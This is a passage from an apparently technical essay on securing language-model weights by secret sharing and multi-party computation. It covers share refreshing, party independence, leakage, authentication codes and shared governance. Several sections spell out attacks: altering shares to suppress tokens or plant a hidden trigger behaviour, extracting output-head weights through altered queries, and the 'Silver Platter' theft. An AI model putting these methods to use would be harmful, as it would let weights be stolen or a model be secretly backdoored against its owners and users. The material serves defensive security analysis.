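| 3 | 3,192 | 1,200 + 750 + 150 = 2,100 | 5,292 |

The secret is twice party 1's share minus party 2's. The new shares give 2 × 1,892 − 3,592 = 192, as before. A thief who has party 1's old share and party 2's new one gets 2 × 1,192 − 3,592 = −1,208, which doesn't reveal the secret unless the thief also knows how far the refresh moved the shares.

Every party contributes to the new randomness so that nobody has to trust a single machine to choose it. In *Pivot* (2026), which protects a shared master key in this way, one honest contribution is enough to randomise the result. The protocol also has no place for a constant term in a contribution, so each one must be a sharing of zero. A party that managed to add a sharing of any other value would alter the weights, which is tampering rather than theft.

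Refreshing works only if someone removes the intruder first. An intruder who is still on party 1's server during the refresh can read the new share, so that party counts as compromised before and after. A thief who collected t + 1 shares within one period can still reconstruct the model after a refresh.

The parties then have to erase their old shares. In *Pivot*, honest servers do this once the new shares are active. They also erase the shares of zero they received, since anyone who had those could compute an old share from the new one. The parties have to erase backups too, because if t + 1 of them each leave last year's share on a backup tape, anyone with those tapes can reconstruct the model, however often the parties have refreshed since. But erasing too early could lose the model if the refresh fails halfway, so the parties need to check the new shares before they delete anything.

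These schemes protect cryptographic keys, which are tiny compared with a model. To refresh a model with 7 billion weights, each party would have to send 56 gigabytes to every other party, or 8 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. With additive sharing, two parties could instead agree on a short seed and expand it into the same list of numbers, which one party adds to its shares and the other subtracts from its own. This needs almost no communication, but the refresh is then only as secure as the generator that expands the seed.

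If a system reuses a long-term mask B on the weights, the servers have to refresh their shares of B on the same schedule as their shares of the weights. A thief who collects both servers' shares of B can unmask the weights without stealing any weight shares.

### How independent are the parties?

How much safety the threshold buys depends on how likely one attacker is to get into several parties. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each party in a given year and that success against one has no bearing on the others. If the thief needs all three shares, the chance of theft is

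0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

If any two of the three are enough, it is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%

We can also assume a 1% chance that a single event exposes every party at once, such as the theft of an administrator's password that works on all the machines.

| Arrangement | Independent break-ins only | With a 1% common failure |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with readable weights | 5% | 5.95% |
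| Three parties, any two shares enough | 0.725% | 1.72% |
| Three parties, all shares needed | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| Five parties, all shares needed | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

If break-ins are independent, splitting the weights among three parties makes theft 400 times less likely than keeping them on one machine. The common failure reduces that factor to about six, and going from three parties to five then makes almost no difference. In that case, the owner would gain more from halving the risk of the common failure than from adding parties.

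Break-ins at different parties are unlikely to be independent even if the parties share no password, because a group skilled enough to break into one is probably skilled enough to break into the next. If the chance is 5% for the first party and 50% for each of the other two after that, the chance of breaking into all three is 1.25%, which is 100 times what it would be if each break-in had an independent 5% chance.

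Against a very strong attacker, the two-of-three arrangement can be less secure than a single machine. If the attacker has a 70% chance of stealing each party's share, the chance of getting at least two of the three is 78.4%. The two arrangements are equally secure at 50%. Above that, the advantage of having three targets outweighs the difficulty of needing two shares.

By the same calculation, refreshing the shares lowers an attacker's chance of collecting two of the three over five years from about 13% to about 3.6%. This assumes the parties remove any intruders and refresh at the end of every year. It also assumes the attacker has a 5% chance of getting into each party each year, which gives a 22.6% chance of getting into a given party at least once in five years.

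Researchers usually justify the non-collusion assumption by the parties' incentives. *P²RAG* (2026), a system for searching private databases, quotes a Microsoft argument that collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against the parties' business interests, and that attackers who separately compromise different systems may be unable to coordinate. These are good reasons to think that two rival companies will not conspire against a customer. They are much weaker against a single intelligence service that breaks into both companies, because it needs neither company's cooperation and does not have to coordinate with another attacker. And although the law may forbid collusion, it can also compel both companies to hand over their shares.

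*Silent Guardians* (2026) evaluates decision trees on two servers and proposes renting the servers from two cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, without telling either about the other. This is possible because the two servers in its protocol do not communicate. Servers that run a language model on shares exchange messages throughout the computation, so an intruder on one server can see where that server sends its messages. Using two clouds is still worthwhile, but the model's owner cannot expect to keep the second cloud secret from an intruder on the first.

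In practice, the parties are often less separate than this. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, note that some companies consider it enough to run the parties on different physical servers, even if one administrator controls them all. Liu and colleagues do not count this as distributed trust, because if both parties run in the same data centre, a malicious employee of the cloud company could read the memory of both. They add that parties who all trust one cloud company could have it run the whole computation without MPC. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, also find that the requirement for separate, independent parties is hard to meet in many deployments.

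Liu and colleagues propose placing the parties near each other for speed, while keeping their administration and equipment separate so that they share no operator. A fire or an armed raid could still affect all the parties in the building.

Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, ran all its MPC servers under its chief executive's personal cloud account, which nobody else could access. The team learned this after Chinese police took the executive away in May 2023, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). Blockworks' *Multichain* reports unauthorised withdrawals of over $130 million. Whoever controlled the account could reach every server, so adding more servers under it would not have helped.

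Shared software is harder to avoid than a shared account, because the parties have to run compatible code and installing the same program is the easiest way to do that. *Synopsis* (2025) describes a system for finding trends in private messages in which one organisation is responsible for all the servers' code. It acknowledges that the servers' operators could together change the code and regain access to future messages. The system still uses a protocol that is secure against malicious parties, partly because the protocol alerts someone in the system when something goes wrong.

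| What the parties have in common | How one event can expose every share | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | An employee reads the memory of all the servers | Different clouds, or each party's own premises |
| Administrators | One stolen login opens every machine | Separate staff without access to each other's systems |
| Software | One flaw or malicious update affects every server | Independently written versions of the protocol |
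| Hardware supplier | The same chip or firmware flaw is present everywhere | Equipment from different makers |
| Legal jurisdiction | One government orders every party to hand over its share | Parties in countries unlikely to act together |

Two deployed systems use some of this separation. According to *P²RAG*, Signal's service for recovering users' data relies on secure hardware from different manufacturers, and Coinbase splits a cryptocurrency wallet between its own server and the user's device. But both protect small secrets, and a phone that can hold a share of a key cannot hold 56 gigabytes of shares and help run a language model.

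### The dealer and other ways around the shares

A dealer knows every mask, so a thief with its records and access to one server can read the weights. Two servers with a dealer are therefore no safer against theft than a two-of-three scheme. Researchers usually call this a two-server system, which makes it sound safer than it is. If each party independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the risk of theft is 0.725%, compared with 0.25% for two servers that make their own triples.

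The dealer is also hard to isolate because it has to supply so much one-time material, 134 gigabytes for 64 tokens in Ma and colleagues' work. A dealer for a busy service would need a fast, permanent connection to both servers. It can limit the damage from a break-in by erasing masks as soon as it has delivered them, provided that no backup or log keeps a copy. Even then, an intruder who was present when the dealer generated the long-term mask B could use that mask for as long as the model stayed in service.

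In some designs, the dealer's records could help a user steal the weights. Belikov and Fedotov describe PermLLM as a two-party computation between the user and the company that hosts the model, with a third party, the dealer, that helps only in advance. If a design of this kind masks the weights with material from the dealer, a user who obtained that material could remove the masks.

A thief may also find a copy of the weights that was never split. Developers save readable checkpoints during training so that a crash does not destroy months of work, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the final model. Engineers also need readable weights to fine-tune the model, unless they do that under MPC too. The machine that first split the weights also had the whole model in memory. A thief who breaks into it gets the whole model if the machine kept the model file, or all but one of the shares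 if it kept the seed that generated them.

These copies affect the risk calculation in the same way as a common failure. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals a readable checkpoint, the overall risk of theft is at least 5%, even if the servers that answer queries are perfectly secure. Splitting the weights for deployment helps little until the owner has found the other copies and protected or erased them.

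### A little from every share

The guarantee of secrecy below the threshold assumes that the thief gets some shares in full and nothing from the rest. But servers can leak information through their running time or power consumption, so an attacker might learn a few bits of every share. *On the Local Leakage Resilience of Linear Secret Sharing Schemes*, by Degwekar, Benhamouda and colleagues, studies this threat. In its model, the attacker chooses what each server leaks, up to a fixed number of bits, but cannot observe two servers jointly. The paper justifies this restriction by the physical separation of the servers, so the justification would not apply to two parties on one machine.

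They show that additive sharing can fail under this kind of leakage. In binary arithmetic, the lowest bits of all the shares reveal the lowest bit of the secret. The earlier example has the same weakness because its numbers wrap around at 65,536, a power of two. The shares 50,123 and 15,605 are both odd, so the weight's encoding, 192, must be even.

One low bit reveals little about a weight, but a few more can reveal all of it. With 8 fractional bits, any weight between −1 and 1 fits in 9 bits. The lowest 9 bits of the two shares are 459 and 245, which add up to 704, or 192 after wrapping around at 512. Higher bits don't affect the result because carries only move upwards.

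Dong and colleagues use 18 fractional bits in 64-bit numbers, so 19 bits from each share are enough to recover a weight in the same range. A side channel that leaked 19 bits for each of 7 billion weights would be unusual, but an intruder who already has access to enough servers could copy only those bits. With two additive shares, that would be about 17 gigabytes from each server instead of 56, which weakens any defence that relies on noticing large transfers.

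Other number systems can be just as vulnerable. *Leakage-Resilient Secret Sharing with Constant Share Size* (2021) gives an attack on every linear scheme whose numbers belong to an "extension field", a number system built from a smaller one with p elements. An attacker who learns log₂ p bits from each share can tell secrets apart with certainty. In the common binary case, where p = 2, that is one bit per share.

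Shamir sharing with arithmetic modulo a prime withstands leakage better. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (Nguyen, October 2026) proved that it withstands one arbitrary bit of leakage from every share even when slightly fewer than half the shares are enough to rebuild the secret. The previous best result applied only when rebuilding the secret took at least 66.8% of the shares. Nguyen lowered that threshold to only 10⁻¹⁴ below one half, and a month later *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) lowered it to 48.9%.

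These theorems apply only when the number of parties is sufficiently large, and two or three servers are nowhere near that. Nguyen also has a result for larger leaks, which applies when rebuilding the secret takes at least a fraction 1/2 + δ of the n shares. It allows a leak of

(δ/24) × log₂ n

bits from each share, rounded down. Since δ is less than 1/2, the formula allows even one bit only if there are more than 2⁴⁸ parties, or about 280 trillion. There is also a limit on what anyone could prove, because Nguyen cites an attack that needs only about log₂ k bits from each share, plus a constant, where k is the number of shares that rebuild the secret.

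Degwekar and colleagues extended their analysis from stored shares to a running protocol with Beaver triples. They proved that the protocol resists local leakage against semi-honest parties, again only with many parties and suitable number systems. The multi-party systems that run language models mostly use two or three servers and arithmetic modulo a power of two, so this research gives them no guarantee.

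Standards do not fill the gap yet. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has called for proposals for splitting cryptographic operations such as signing and decryption among several parties, but the call does not cover running a whole language model. NIST requires a proof of security against malicious parties, but recognises that security also depends on side channels and on how people deploy the scheme. Its first report on the proposals is due in about 2027.

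For now, an owner has to prevent leaks in the hardware and software themselves, for instance by ensuring that running times do not depend on the shares. Refreshing the shares often also helps, because an attacker cannot combine bits leaked by one server before a refresh with bits leaked by another after it. Refreshing does not help against an attacker who can read the same low bits from every server between two refreshes.

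## Can a compromised party tamper with the model?

A party can change a weight without being able to read it. In the earlier example, the owner encoded a weight of 0.75 as 192 and split it into shares of 50,123 for party A and 15,605 for party B. Suppose an intruder on B's machine adds 512 to B's share, making it 16,117. The shares now add up to 66,240, or 704 after wrapping around at 65,536. Dividing by 256 gives a weight of 2.75.

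The intruder doesn't know the old weight or the new one, but knows that the weight went up by exactly 2, because 512 is the encoding of 2. A can't detect the change, because 16,117 looks as random as 15,605 did, and any number B holds combines with A's share to make some valid weight. Secret sharing alone therefore hides the weights but doesn't stop a compromised party from changing them undetected.

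Protocols for semi-honest parties don't guard against tampering with the model, because they assume that every party follows the protocol. FuseFSS (Ma et al.), Puma and Sigma all make this assumption.

### What an intruder can change without reading the weights

The parties know the model's architecture, so an intruder knows which layer and position each share belongs to. The intruder can choose what to shift and by how much.

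The easiest target is the final list of token scores. Just before the servers send the user their shares of the scores, the intruder can subtract 10 from one token's score. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this divides the token's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model almost never produces it. An intruder could stop a model from writing "not", or cut every answer short by adding 50 to the score of the token that ends an answer.

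A compromised server can damage a layer just as easily by adding large random numbers to its shares of the weight matrix, which turns the layer's output into noise. Smaller changes might make the model slightly worse at everything, and its operators could mistake the decline for the effect of rounding errors.

An intruder can also leave the stored shares alone and send false messages. In a multiplication with a Beaver triple, the servers reveal D = X − A, where X is the activation and A is its mask. If one server's message raises D by e, both servers get shares of (X + e)Y instead of XY. In the earlier example, with X = 7 and Y = 5, raising D by 10 gives 17 × 5 = 85 instead of 35. The change affects a single query, and anyone who inspects the disks afterwards finds nothing wrong. If the server can tell which customer sent a query, the intruder can tamper with only that customer's answers.

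Giving the model a precise hidden behaviour is harder. To make a model write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, an attacker would normally train a readable copy and see how each weight changes. An attacker who had those changes could add them to one party's shares without seeing the weights, but getting them is difficult. If the owner built the model from a publicly released one, the attacker could train the public version and hope that the same changes work on the owner's model. Otherwise, they would have to shift weights, query the model and try again. No published experiment seems to have tried either method on a secret-shared language model, so we don't know how many attempts it would take.

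### Authentication codes

The standard defence attaches a code to every shared value, so that anyone who changes the value must also make a matching change to the code. The code is the value multiplied by a secret key, and the parties hold the key, the value and the code only as shares. The best-known protocols that do this belong to the SPDZ family, which dates from 2012.

For example, let the arithmetic wrap around at 101. The key is 37 and the value is 12, so the code is 37 × 12 = 444, which wraps around to 40.

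| Quantity | Total | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 37 | 60 | 78 |
| Value | 12 | 70 | 43 |
| Code | 40 | 15 | 25 |

If B adds 5 to its share of the value, the parties open 17 instead of 12. The correct code for 17 is 23, so B would also have to add 84 to its share of the code, because 40 + 84 wraps around to 23. This 84 is the key, 37, times 5, after wrapping around. B can't calculate it without the key, and B's share of the key reveals nothing about the key. B can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right.

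The parties can check the code without revealing the key. Each takes its share of the code and subtracts its share of the key times the opened value. If the value is genuine, the two results add up to 0. Here they don't:

A: 15 − 60 × 17 = −1,005, which wraps around to 5

B: 25 − 78 × 17 = −1,301, which wraps around to 12

The total is 17 rather than 0, so the parties stop. They have to commit to their results before revealing them, for instance by first exchanging fingerprints of the numbers. Otherwise B could wait for A's 5 and reply with 96, which makes the total 0.

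The parties update the codes as they compute. When they add two values, they also add the codes, and when they multiply a value by a public number, they multiply its code by the same number. To multiply two secret values, they use Beaver triples that also have codes. Once a batch of opened values is fixed, they can draw random multipliers and check one weighted sum of the batch instead of checking each value separately.

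With realistic parameters, a cheating party has almost no chance of passing the checks by guessing. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses arithmetic that wraps around at the prime p = 2⁶¹ − 1. A false value passes one check with probability less than 2/p, or about one in a billion billion. With three independent keys, the chance that a false value passes in any of four billion batches is about 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

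The codes take up space, though. With three keys, each party stores 32 bytes per number instead of 8, so its share of a model with 7 billion weights would grow from 56 gigabytes to 224.

This simple code is weak in the arithmetic used by most systems that run language models, where numbers wrap around at a power of two. Suppose they wrap around at 65,536 and a cheater adds 32,768 to a value. To match, the code must change by 32,768 times the key, which wraps around to 0 if the key is even and 32,768 if it is odd. The cheater therefore has a 50% chance of guessing the right change. A variant called SPDZ2k fixes this by adding extra bits to every number.

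A valid code proves only that a number hasn't changed since it got its code. If the dealer who prepares a Beaver triple gives a wrong value for AB a valid code, any product computed with that triple will be wrong but still pass the check. The parties must therefore either trust the dealer to prepare the triples correctly as well as keep them secret, or use up some triples to test the others.

### Comparing copies

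Dong and colleagues use replicated sharing in Puma, which makes some cheating easy to detect because two servers hold each piece of a weight. Suppose the owner splits 192 into the pieces 20,000, 30,000 and 15,728. Server 1 holds the first and second pieces, server 2 the second and third, and server 3 the third and first. If an intruder on server 1 changes the second piece to 30,512, server 2 still has 30,000, so comparing the two copies reveals the change.

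Server 3 detects the difference when the servers open a value. It doesn't have the second piece, so the other two servers each send it a copy, and the copies don't match. To save traffic, one of those servers can instead send a short fingerprint covering many pieces at once. Server 3 can't tell which copy is right, so it can only stop.

Comparing copies isn't enough to catch errors in multiplication. Each server computes a new piece of the product by itself and passes a copy to a neighbour, so if the piece is wrong, both copies are wrong and still agree. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines replicated sharing with authentication codes, which expose errors that a server adds before it passes on its piece.

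Comparisons, such as testing whether a number is negative, need further checks. Each server takes a turn as dealer, making function secret sharing keys for the other two, and a malicious server could make keys for the wrong function. The keys expand into a table that should contain a single 1, with 0 everywhere else. The two recipients check that the entries add up to 1 and that the 1 is in the agreed position, without revealing that position. Every pair of servers then runs the comparison. If one of the three servers cheats, the other two form an honest pair, and the codes show whether the remaining pairs' results are consistent with the honest pair's result.

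### When the honest parties can still finish

Detecting a false share is easier than correcting it. Take the earlier Shamir example, where the secret is 192, the threshold is 1 and the shares are points on a straight line. Three parties should hold 1,192, 2,192 and 3,192, but party 2 reports 2,704. The three points no longer lie on a line, so someone has lied. But any two points make a line, and each pair gives a different secret:

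- Parties 1 and 2 give −320.
- Parties 1 and 3 give 192.
- Parties 2 and 3 give 1,728.

The parties cannot tell from the numbers which pair is honest. If a fourth party reports 4,192, three of the points lie on one line and party 2's does not, so the others can discard that point and continue.

The same counting works for larger groups. Cryptographers proved in the late 1980s that n parties can always finish with the correct result if fewer than n/3 of them are malicious and every pair has a private channel. They can tolerate any number below n/2 if they also have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message, and accept a tiny chance of error. In that case, the parties attach codes to their shares so that they can detect a false share even without a large majority of true ones.

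When half or more of the parties may be malicious, no protocol can guarantee a result for every computation. Two parties therefore generally have to accept security with abort, as do larger groups that want to preserve secrecy even if all but one party is compromised.

| Arrangement | Shares a thief needs | Lost shares the weights survive | False shares the others can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, additive | 2 | 0 | 0 |
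| Three parties, additive | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three parties, Shamir with threshold 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, but they can detect one |
| Four parties, Shamir with threshold 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Seven parties, Shamir with threshold 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A seven-party setup with a threshold of 2 protects fairly well against both theft and sabotage, but the owner has to find seven really independent organisations. Packed sharing doesn't help here, because the protocols of Zhang and colleagues assume semi-honest parties.

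Losing a party can stop the running service even when the stored weights are recoverable. With Shamir sharing at threshold t, any t + 1 parties can rebuild a weight, but completing a multiplication takes 2t + 1 because multiplying shares doubles the degree of the polynomial. With three parties and a threshold of 1, the weights can still be rebuilt after the loss of any one party, but the model stops answering until someone replaces that party.

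### Stopping the service, and starting it again

Under security with abort, one malicious party can halt the model at any time. Xue and colleagues state that their design does not prevent this, and that a party may quit after receiving its own output while the others get nothing. That unfairness matters little when only the user receives the answer. The power to halt the model matters much more, because someone who wants to extort the owner can gain it by compromising any one of the parties.

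Ordinary faults add up in the same way. If the model needs all three parties and each is independently available 99.9% of the time, the model is available 99.7% of the time. That is about 26 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 for a single party.

After an abort, the operators have to find out whether an attack or a fault such as a broken network card caused it. Many protocols don't identify the cheater, so a malicious party can keep forcing aborts and blaming the other parties. Protocols with "identifiable abort" have more overhead, but they do identify the cheater, so the other parties can replace it.

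How the surviving parties replace the lost one depends on the sharing scheme. Under replicated sharing, the two survivors together hold both of the lost party's pieces, so each copies one to the new party. Under Shamir sharing, the survivors can work out the lost share, but if they sent the new party their own shares, it could rebuild the weight. So they mask what they send with a random number they agree on. Suppose the lost share is party 2's, 2,192, which is halfway between party 1's share of 1,192 and party 3's share of 3,192. If the random number is 700, party 1 subtracts it and sends 492, while party 3 adds it and sends 3,892. The new party averages the two and gets 2,192, but it learns nothing about the weight because it doesn't know the random number. Each survivor has to send as much data as its whole share contains.

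With additive sharing, no one can recompute a lost share, so the parties need a backup. It's safer for each party to back up its own share in a separate place, under its own key, than to keep a readable copy of the model in a vault, where a thief could steal all the weights at once. The parties have to replace these backups after every refresh. If a party loses its share and its backup is older than the last refresh, the backup won't fit the others' shares and the weights are lost.

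### When tampering becomes theft

In the attacks described so far, the intruder changes the model without learning anything about it. But an intruder who can alter a computation and also see its result can use the alteration to learn about the model.

An intruder who controls one server and has an ordinary user account can extract some of the model's weights. They submit a prompt and note each token's score. Then they submit it again and add 1 to their server's share of one activation just before the last matrix multiplication. Each score is a sum of activations times weights, so it changes by the weight that connects it to that activation. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one altered query reveals 32,000 weights to within rounding. After 4,096 altered queries, one for each activation, the intruder has the entire output head, about 2% of the model. The method is much slower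 if the user receives only the chosen token instead of all the scores.

The earlier layers are better protected because nonlinear functions lie between them and the output, but an attacker can get past some of these too. ReLU, a function common in image-recognition networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the attacker adds a large enough constant to every input to make them all positive, ReLU passes them on unchanged. The attacker can then solve for the weights with ordinary linear algebra.

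Muse, a system published in 2021, drew attention to this kind of attack by malicious clients. In the two-party protocols it targeted, the client is one of the computing parties and can alter its shares during the run. Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) also warn that malicious clients can make semi-honest protocols leak a model's parameters. They note that earlier defences added authentication codes, which slowed responses and increased traffic, and they use function secret sharing to reduce the overhead of checking the codes. Keeping users out of the computation stops a malicious client from carrying out this attack alone, but a compromised server working with a user could still do it.

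Yes-or-no results can also leak information. Suppose the servers test whether a secret number x is negative, and an intruder subtracts 5 from it first. The result flips if x was 3 but not if x was 8. The intruder learns whether x was below 5 by watching whether the final answer changes or the run fails, and can then try other shifts to narrow it down. Cryptographers call this selective failure. To prevent this, Xue and colleagues have the parties check every opened value before anything depends on it, and release no output until the check succeeds.

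They also guard against an intruder who resets a server to make it reuse a mask, which would reveal the difference between two activations. Their design records all the random material the servers have used and discards a session's unused material after any failure.

Sperling and Kulkarni describe a much more direct theft, the "Silver Platter" attack, in *SONNI* (2025). It targets homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data, rather than secret sharing. The model's provider and the client each encrypt their data under their own key, and a third-party server computes an answer that takes both keys to decrypt. A malicious server working with the client returns encrypted weights instead of the answer. The provider, believing they are the answer, helps decrypt them for the client. Nothing looks unusual to the provider, so the pair can repeat this until they have every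 weight.

Sperling and Kulkarni use decoys to defend against tampering. The provider mixes secret test inputs into the client's data and a secret test function into the model, at positions the server doesn't know. The provider helps decrypt the answer only if the client can show that the test results are right. They calculate that cheating has about a 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of success, but their model had only 32,000 parameters.

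One dishonest server can't do the same with secret-shared weights. If it sends the user its share of a weight, the honest server still sends its share of the answer, and the two shares add up to a meaningless value. This protection fails if one program controls what both servers send, because an intruder who takes over that program can make both send their shares of the weights.

### What protection costs on real models

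Protocols that withstand malicious parties have now run small language models. Mosformer uses three servers outside the owner's control, which hold shares of both the weights and the prompt, and it detects cheating by any one of them. Cheng and colleagues tested it on BERT-base and GPT2-base, which have roughly 110 and 124 million weights, and also ran it without the checks for comparison. On a fast local network, an answer from BERT-base took 25.6 seconds with the checks and 10.9 without, and GPT2-base took 17.4 seconds instead of 5.7. With the checks, the servers exchanged four times as much data for BERT-base and almost seven times as much for GPT2-base.

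Those times leave out preparation, which took another 109 seconds for BERT-base with the checks. Cheng and colleagues point out that Mosformer answers faster than Puma, which took 44 seconds and has no protection against malicious servers. But Puma needs no separate preparation, so Mosformer took three times as long in total.

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case of two parties, one of which may be malicious. A trusted dealer supplies function secret sharing keys and other random material with authentication codes. The codes roughly double the preparation. In Xue and colleagues' model of protocols like SHARK, the material for one BERT-base query grew from 17.1 to 37.6 gigabytes, and sending it took up 86% of the total time. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shortens the keys. It runs 1.49 to 2.69 times as fast as SHARK and cuts communication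 for BERT-base by two thirds.

In October 2026, Xue and colleagues proposed putting the dealer into hardware. Their design, VIGOR-DFA, adds a small protected module beside the memory cache of each server's graphics processor. The modules generate the random material locally, so nobody has to send it, and they check everything the graphics processor computes. An intruder may control all of one server except its module. The design is much faster than either of the others, but the figures come from a performance model calibrated on earlier hardware, not from a finished chip.

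| System | What an intruder may control | What the owner must trust | BERT-base without checks | With checks | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosformer, including preparation | One of three servers | The other two servers | 74.7 s | 135.1 s | 1.8× |
| Protocols like SHARK (modelled) | One of two servers | The other server and the dealer | 18.8 s | 43.9 s | 2.3× |
| VIGOR-DFA (modelled) | One of two servers, except its module | The other server and both modules | 1.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.7× |

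All three provide security with abort. Their absolute times are not directly comparable because the hardware and networks differ, but the slowdowns are similar. Protection against tampering makes a run about two or three times as long, which is modest for a lab that has already accepted the much larger overhead of MPC itself.

VIGOR-DFA is fast because it requires the owner to trust the modules with secrets. Xue and colleagues say that the design relocates trust rather than removing it, since the modules know the masks and can recover the private inputs. If those inputs are the model's weights, someone who compromised a module could steal the model. Their proof does not cover physical attacks on the modules. For owners who don't trust the chip maker, they suggest a slower design in which the hardware never receives the full authentication keys.

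The checks take longer when the parties are farther apart, because each check needs an extra exchange of messages. When a message and its reply take 70 milliseconds, Xue and colleagues estimate that BERT-base takes 89.7 seconds, including 39 seconds for the checks. Moving the parties to different countries protects them from a single government but makes every check slower.

Adding parties also increases communication. In many protocols, the traffic for nonlinear functions grows with the square of the number of parties, so doubling the parties quadruples the data. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this traffic grow in proportion to the number of parties, while still protecting against malicious ones. It runs up to 18.9 times as fast as other frameworks such as MP-SPDZ and MD-ML, with up to 103 times less communication. These comparisons are with other frameworks, so they don't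 show how much overhead the protection itself adds. But proportional growth would make it more practical to use seven or more parties, a group that could also correct errors.

*Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls the semi-honest and honest-majority security models "overly idealistic" and adds a helper to speed up protection against a malicious majority. The criticism also applies to Mosformer, because an intruder who takes over two of its three servers can read the model and alter it freely.

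All of these tests used models far smaller than frontier models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, finds that most evaluations of cryptographic inference stop at models about the size of BERT. Checking for tampering takes far fewer resources when the server is allowed to see the weights. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop can verify the output of a 400-billion-parameter model as a server generates it, at 7 to 15 tokens per second. That would suit a user who worries about tampering, but it doesn't protect the owner from theft of the weights.

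### Weights that were wrong from the start

These checks make sure that the parties compute correctly with the weights they received. If someone altered the weights before the owner split them, the parties will run the altered model and every authentication code will still be valid. An attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour may therefore prefer to target the training pipeline, where the weights are still readable, rather than any of the parties.

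A commitment reduces this risk. After testing a model, the owner computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight file, and the people who approve releases sign the fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. Xue and colleagues describe a protected loader that computes the fingerprint of the weights it is about to split and stops if it doesn't match the approved one. They require the approval to come from the client or an independent authority, since an untrusted server could otherwise approve its own weights. A fingerprint of the model's architecture isn't enough, because two models with the same architecture can behave very differently.

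The fingerprint should cover a version number too. Otherwise an intruder could load an older approved model with a known weakness and still pass the check.

Once the loader has attached authentication codes to the shares, the parties can use the codes to check that every later run uses the approved weights, so they don't have to repeat the fingerprint check for each query. At the start, though, they have to check that their shares are consistent with each other. In 1987, Paul Feldman published a scheme in which the owner also publishes a disguised version of each secret, which every party can use to check its share. The scheme works well for cryptographic keys, but it would expose model weights. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone could disguise each value in the same way and see which one matches. Later schemes prevent this by adding a random number to the disguise.

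A commitment proves that the parties are running the version that someone approved, but the approval may have been a mistake. If a poisoned update gets through the owner's tests, every party will install it and every check will pass. Testing is unlikely to catch a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, because the testers would have to guess the phrase. The owner can require several people to approve each update. The owner can also have the parties keep their shares of the previous version in case they need to restore it, though those shares need the same protection as the current ones.

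## Does distributing the weights stop unauthorised use and copying through outputs?

Even if the weights are approved and the computation is correct, the model still answers anyone the parties let in. Under MPC, the API key in the Anthropic incident of April 2026 would still have worked if every party had accepted it. Someone trying to misuse the model has to get past several organisations instead of one, but how much that helps depends on what each organisation can see and refuse.

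### A veto over every run

With additive sharing, a run cannot finish without every party, so any party can stop it by doing nothing.

With a lower threshold, some parties may be able to run the model even when others refuse. If seven parties use Shamir sharing with a threshold of 2, each multiplication needs five of them, so the service stops when three refuse. But any three parties can pool their shares, rebuild the weights and run the model on an ordinary server, even if the other four object.

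| Arrangement | Refusals that stop the service | Parties who can rebuild the weights and ignore a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, additive | 1 | 2 |
| Three parties, additive | 1 | 3 |
| Three parties, replicated or Shamir with threshold 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seven parties, Shamir with threshold 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seven parties, additive | 1 | 7 |

Of these, only additive sharing gives each party a veto that the others cannot bypass, but anyone who breaks into a party gains its veto too. A party can also make its refusal permanent by erasing its share, unless someone has a backup.

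In systems that depend on a dealer, the dealer can also block queries, because each query uses up one-time material that the dealer supplies. If the dealer supplies enough for 1,000 queries a day, the service can answer at most that many, however many API keys someone has stolen.

The veto gives little protection unless each party decides for itself which requests to run. If a single gateway checks every user's credentials and the parties run whatever it forwards, an intruder in the gateway can use the model freely without obtaining any share of the weights. It is safer if users sign their requests and each party checks the signature against its own list of accounts and limits. Breaking into one party's account system would then not be enough to authorise a run, although a stolen signing key that every party accepts would still work.

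### Shared model governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of arrangement as "shared model governance", which it defines as distributing control over a model's training or use so that neither can go ahead unless all the parties agree. The two-of-three schemes in the table don't meet that definition. The paper's examples include investors who pool money to train a model but have different requirements for how to train it, and a research collaboration between state-backed institutes in different countries.

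In the MPC version, the model's creator splits each parameter into shares and distributes them among shareholders. In a version with homomorphic encryption, reading a result requires every party's private key. In a version with secure hardware, the chip proves to all the parties which program it is running. Another option, model splitting, gives each party different parameters in readable form.

Shared governance was mostly an idea when Reuel and colleagues wrote about it. They noted that even the best encrypted deep learning ran about 100 times slower than ordinary deep learning. They called for proof-of-concept demonstrations of shared governance using MPC or homomorphic encryption, and described the secure-hardware version as hypothetical.

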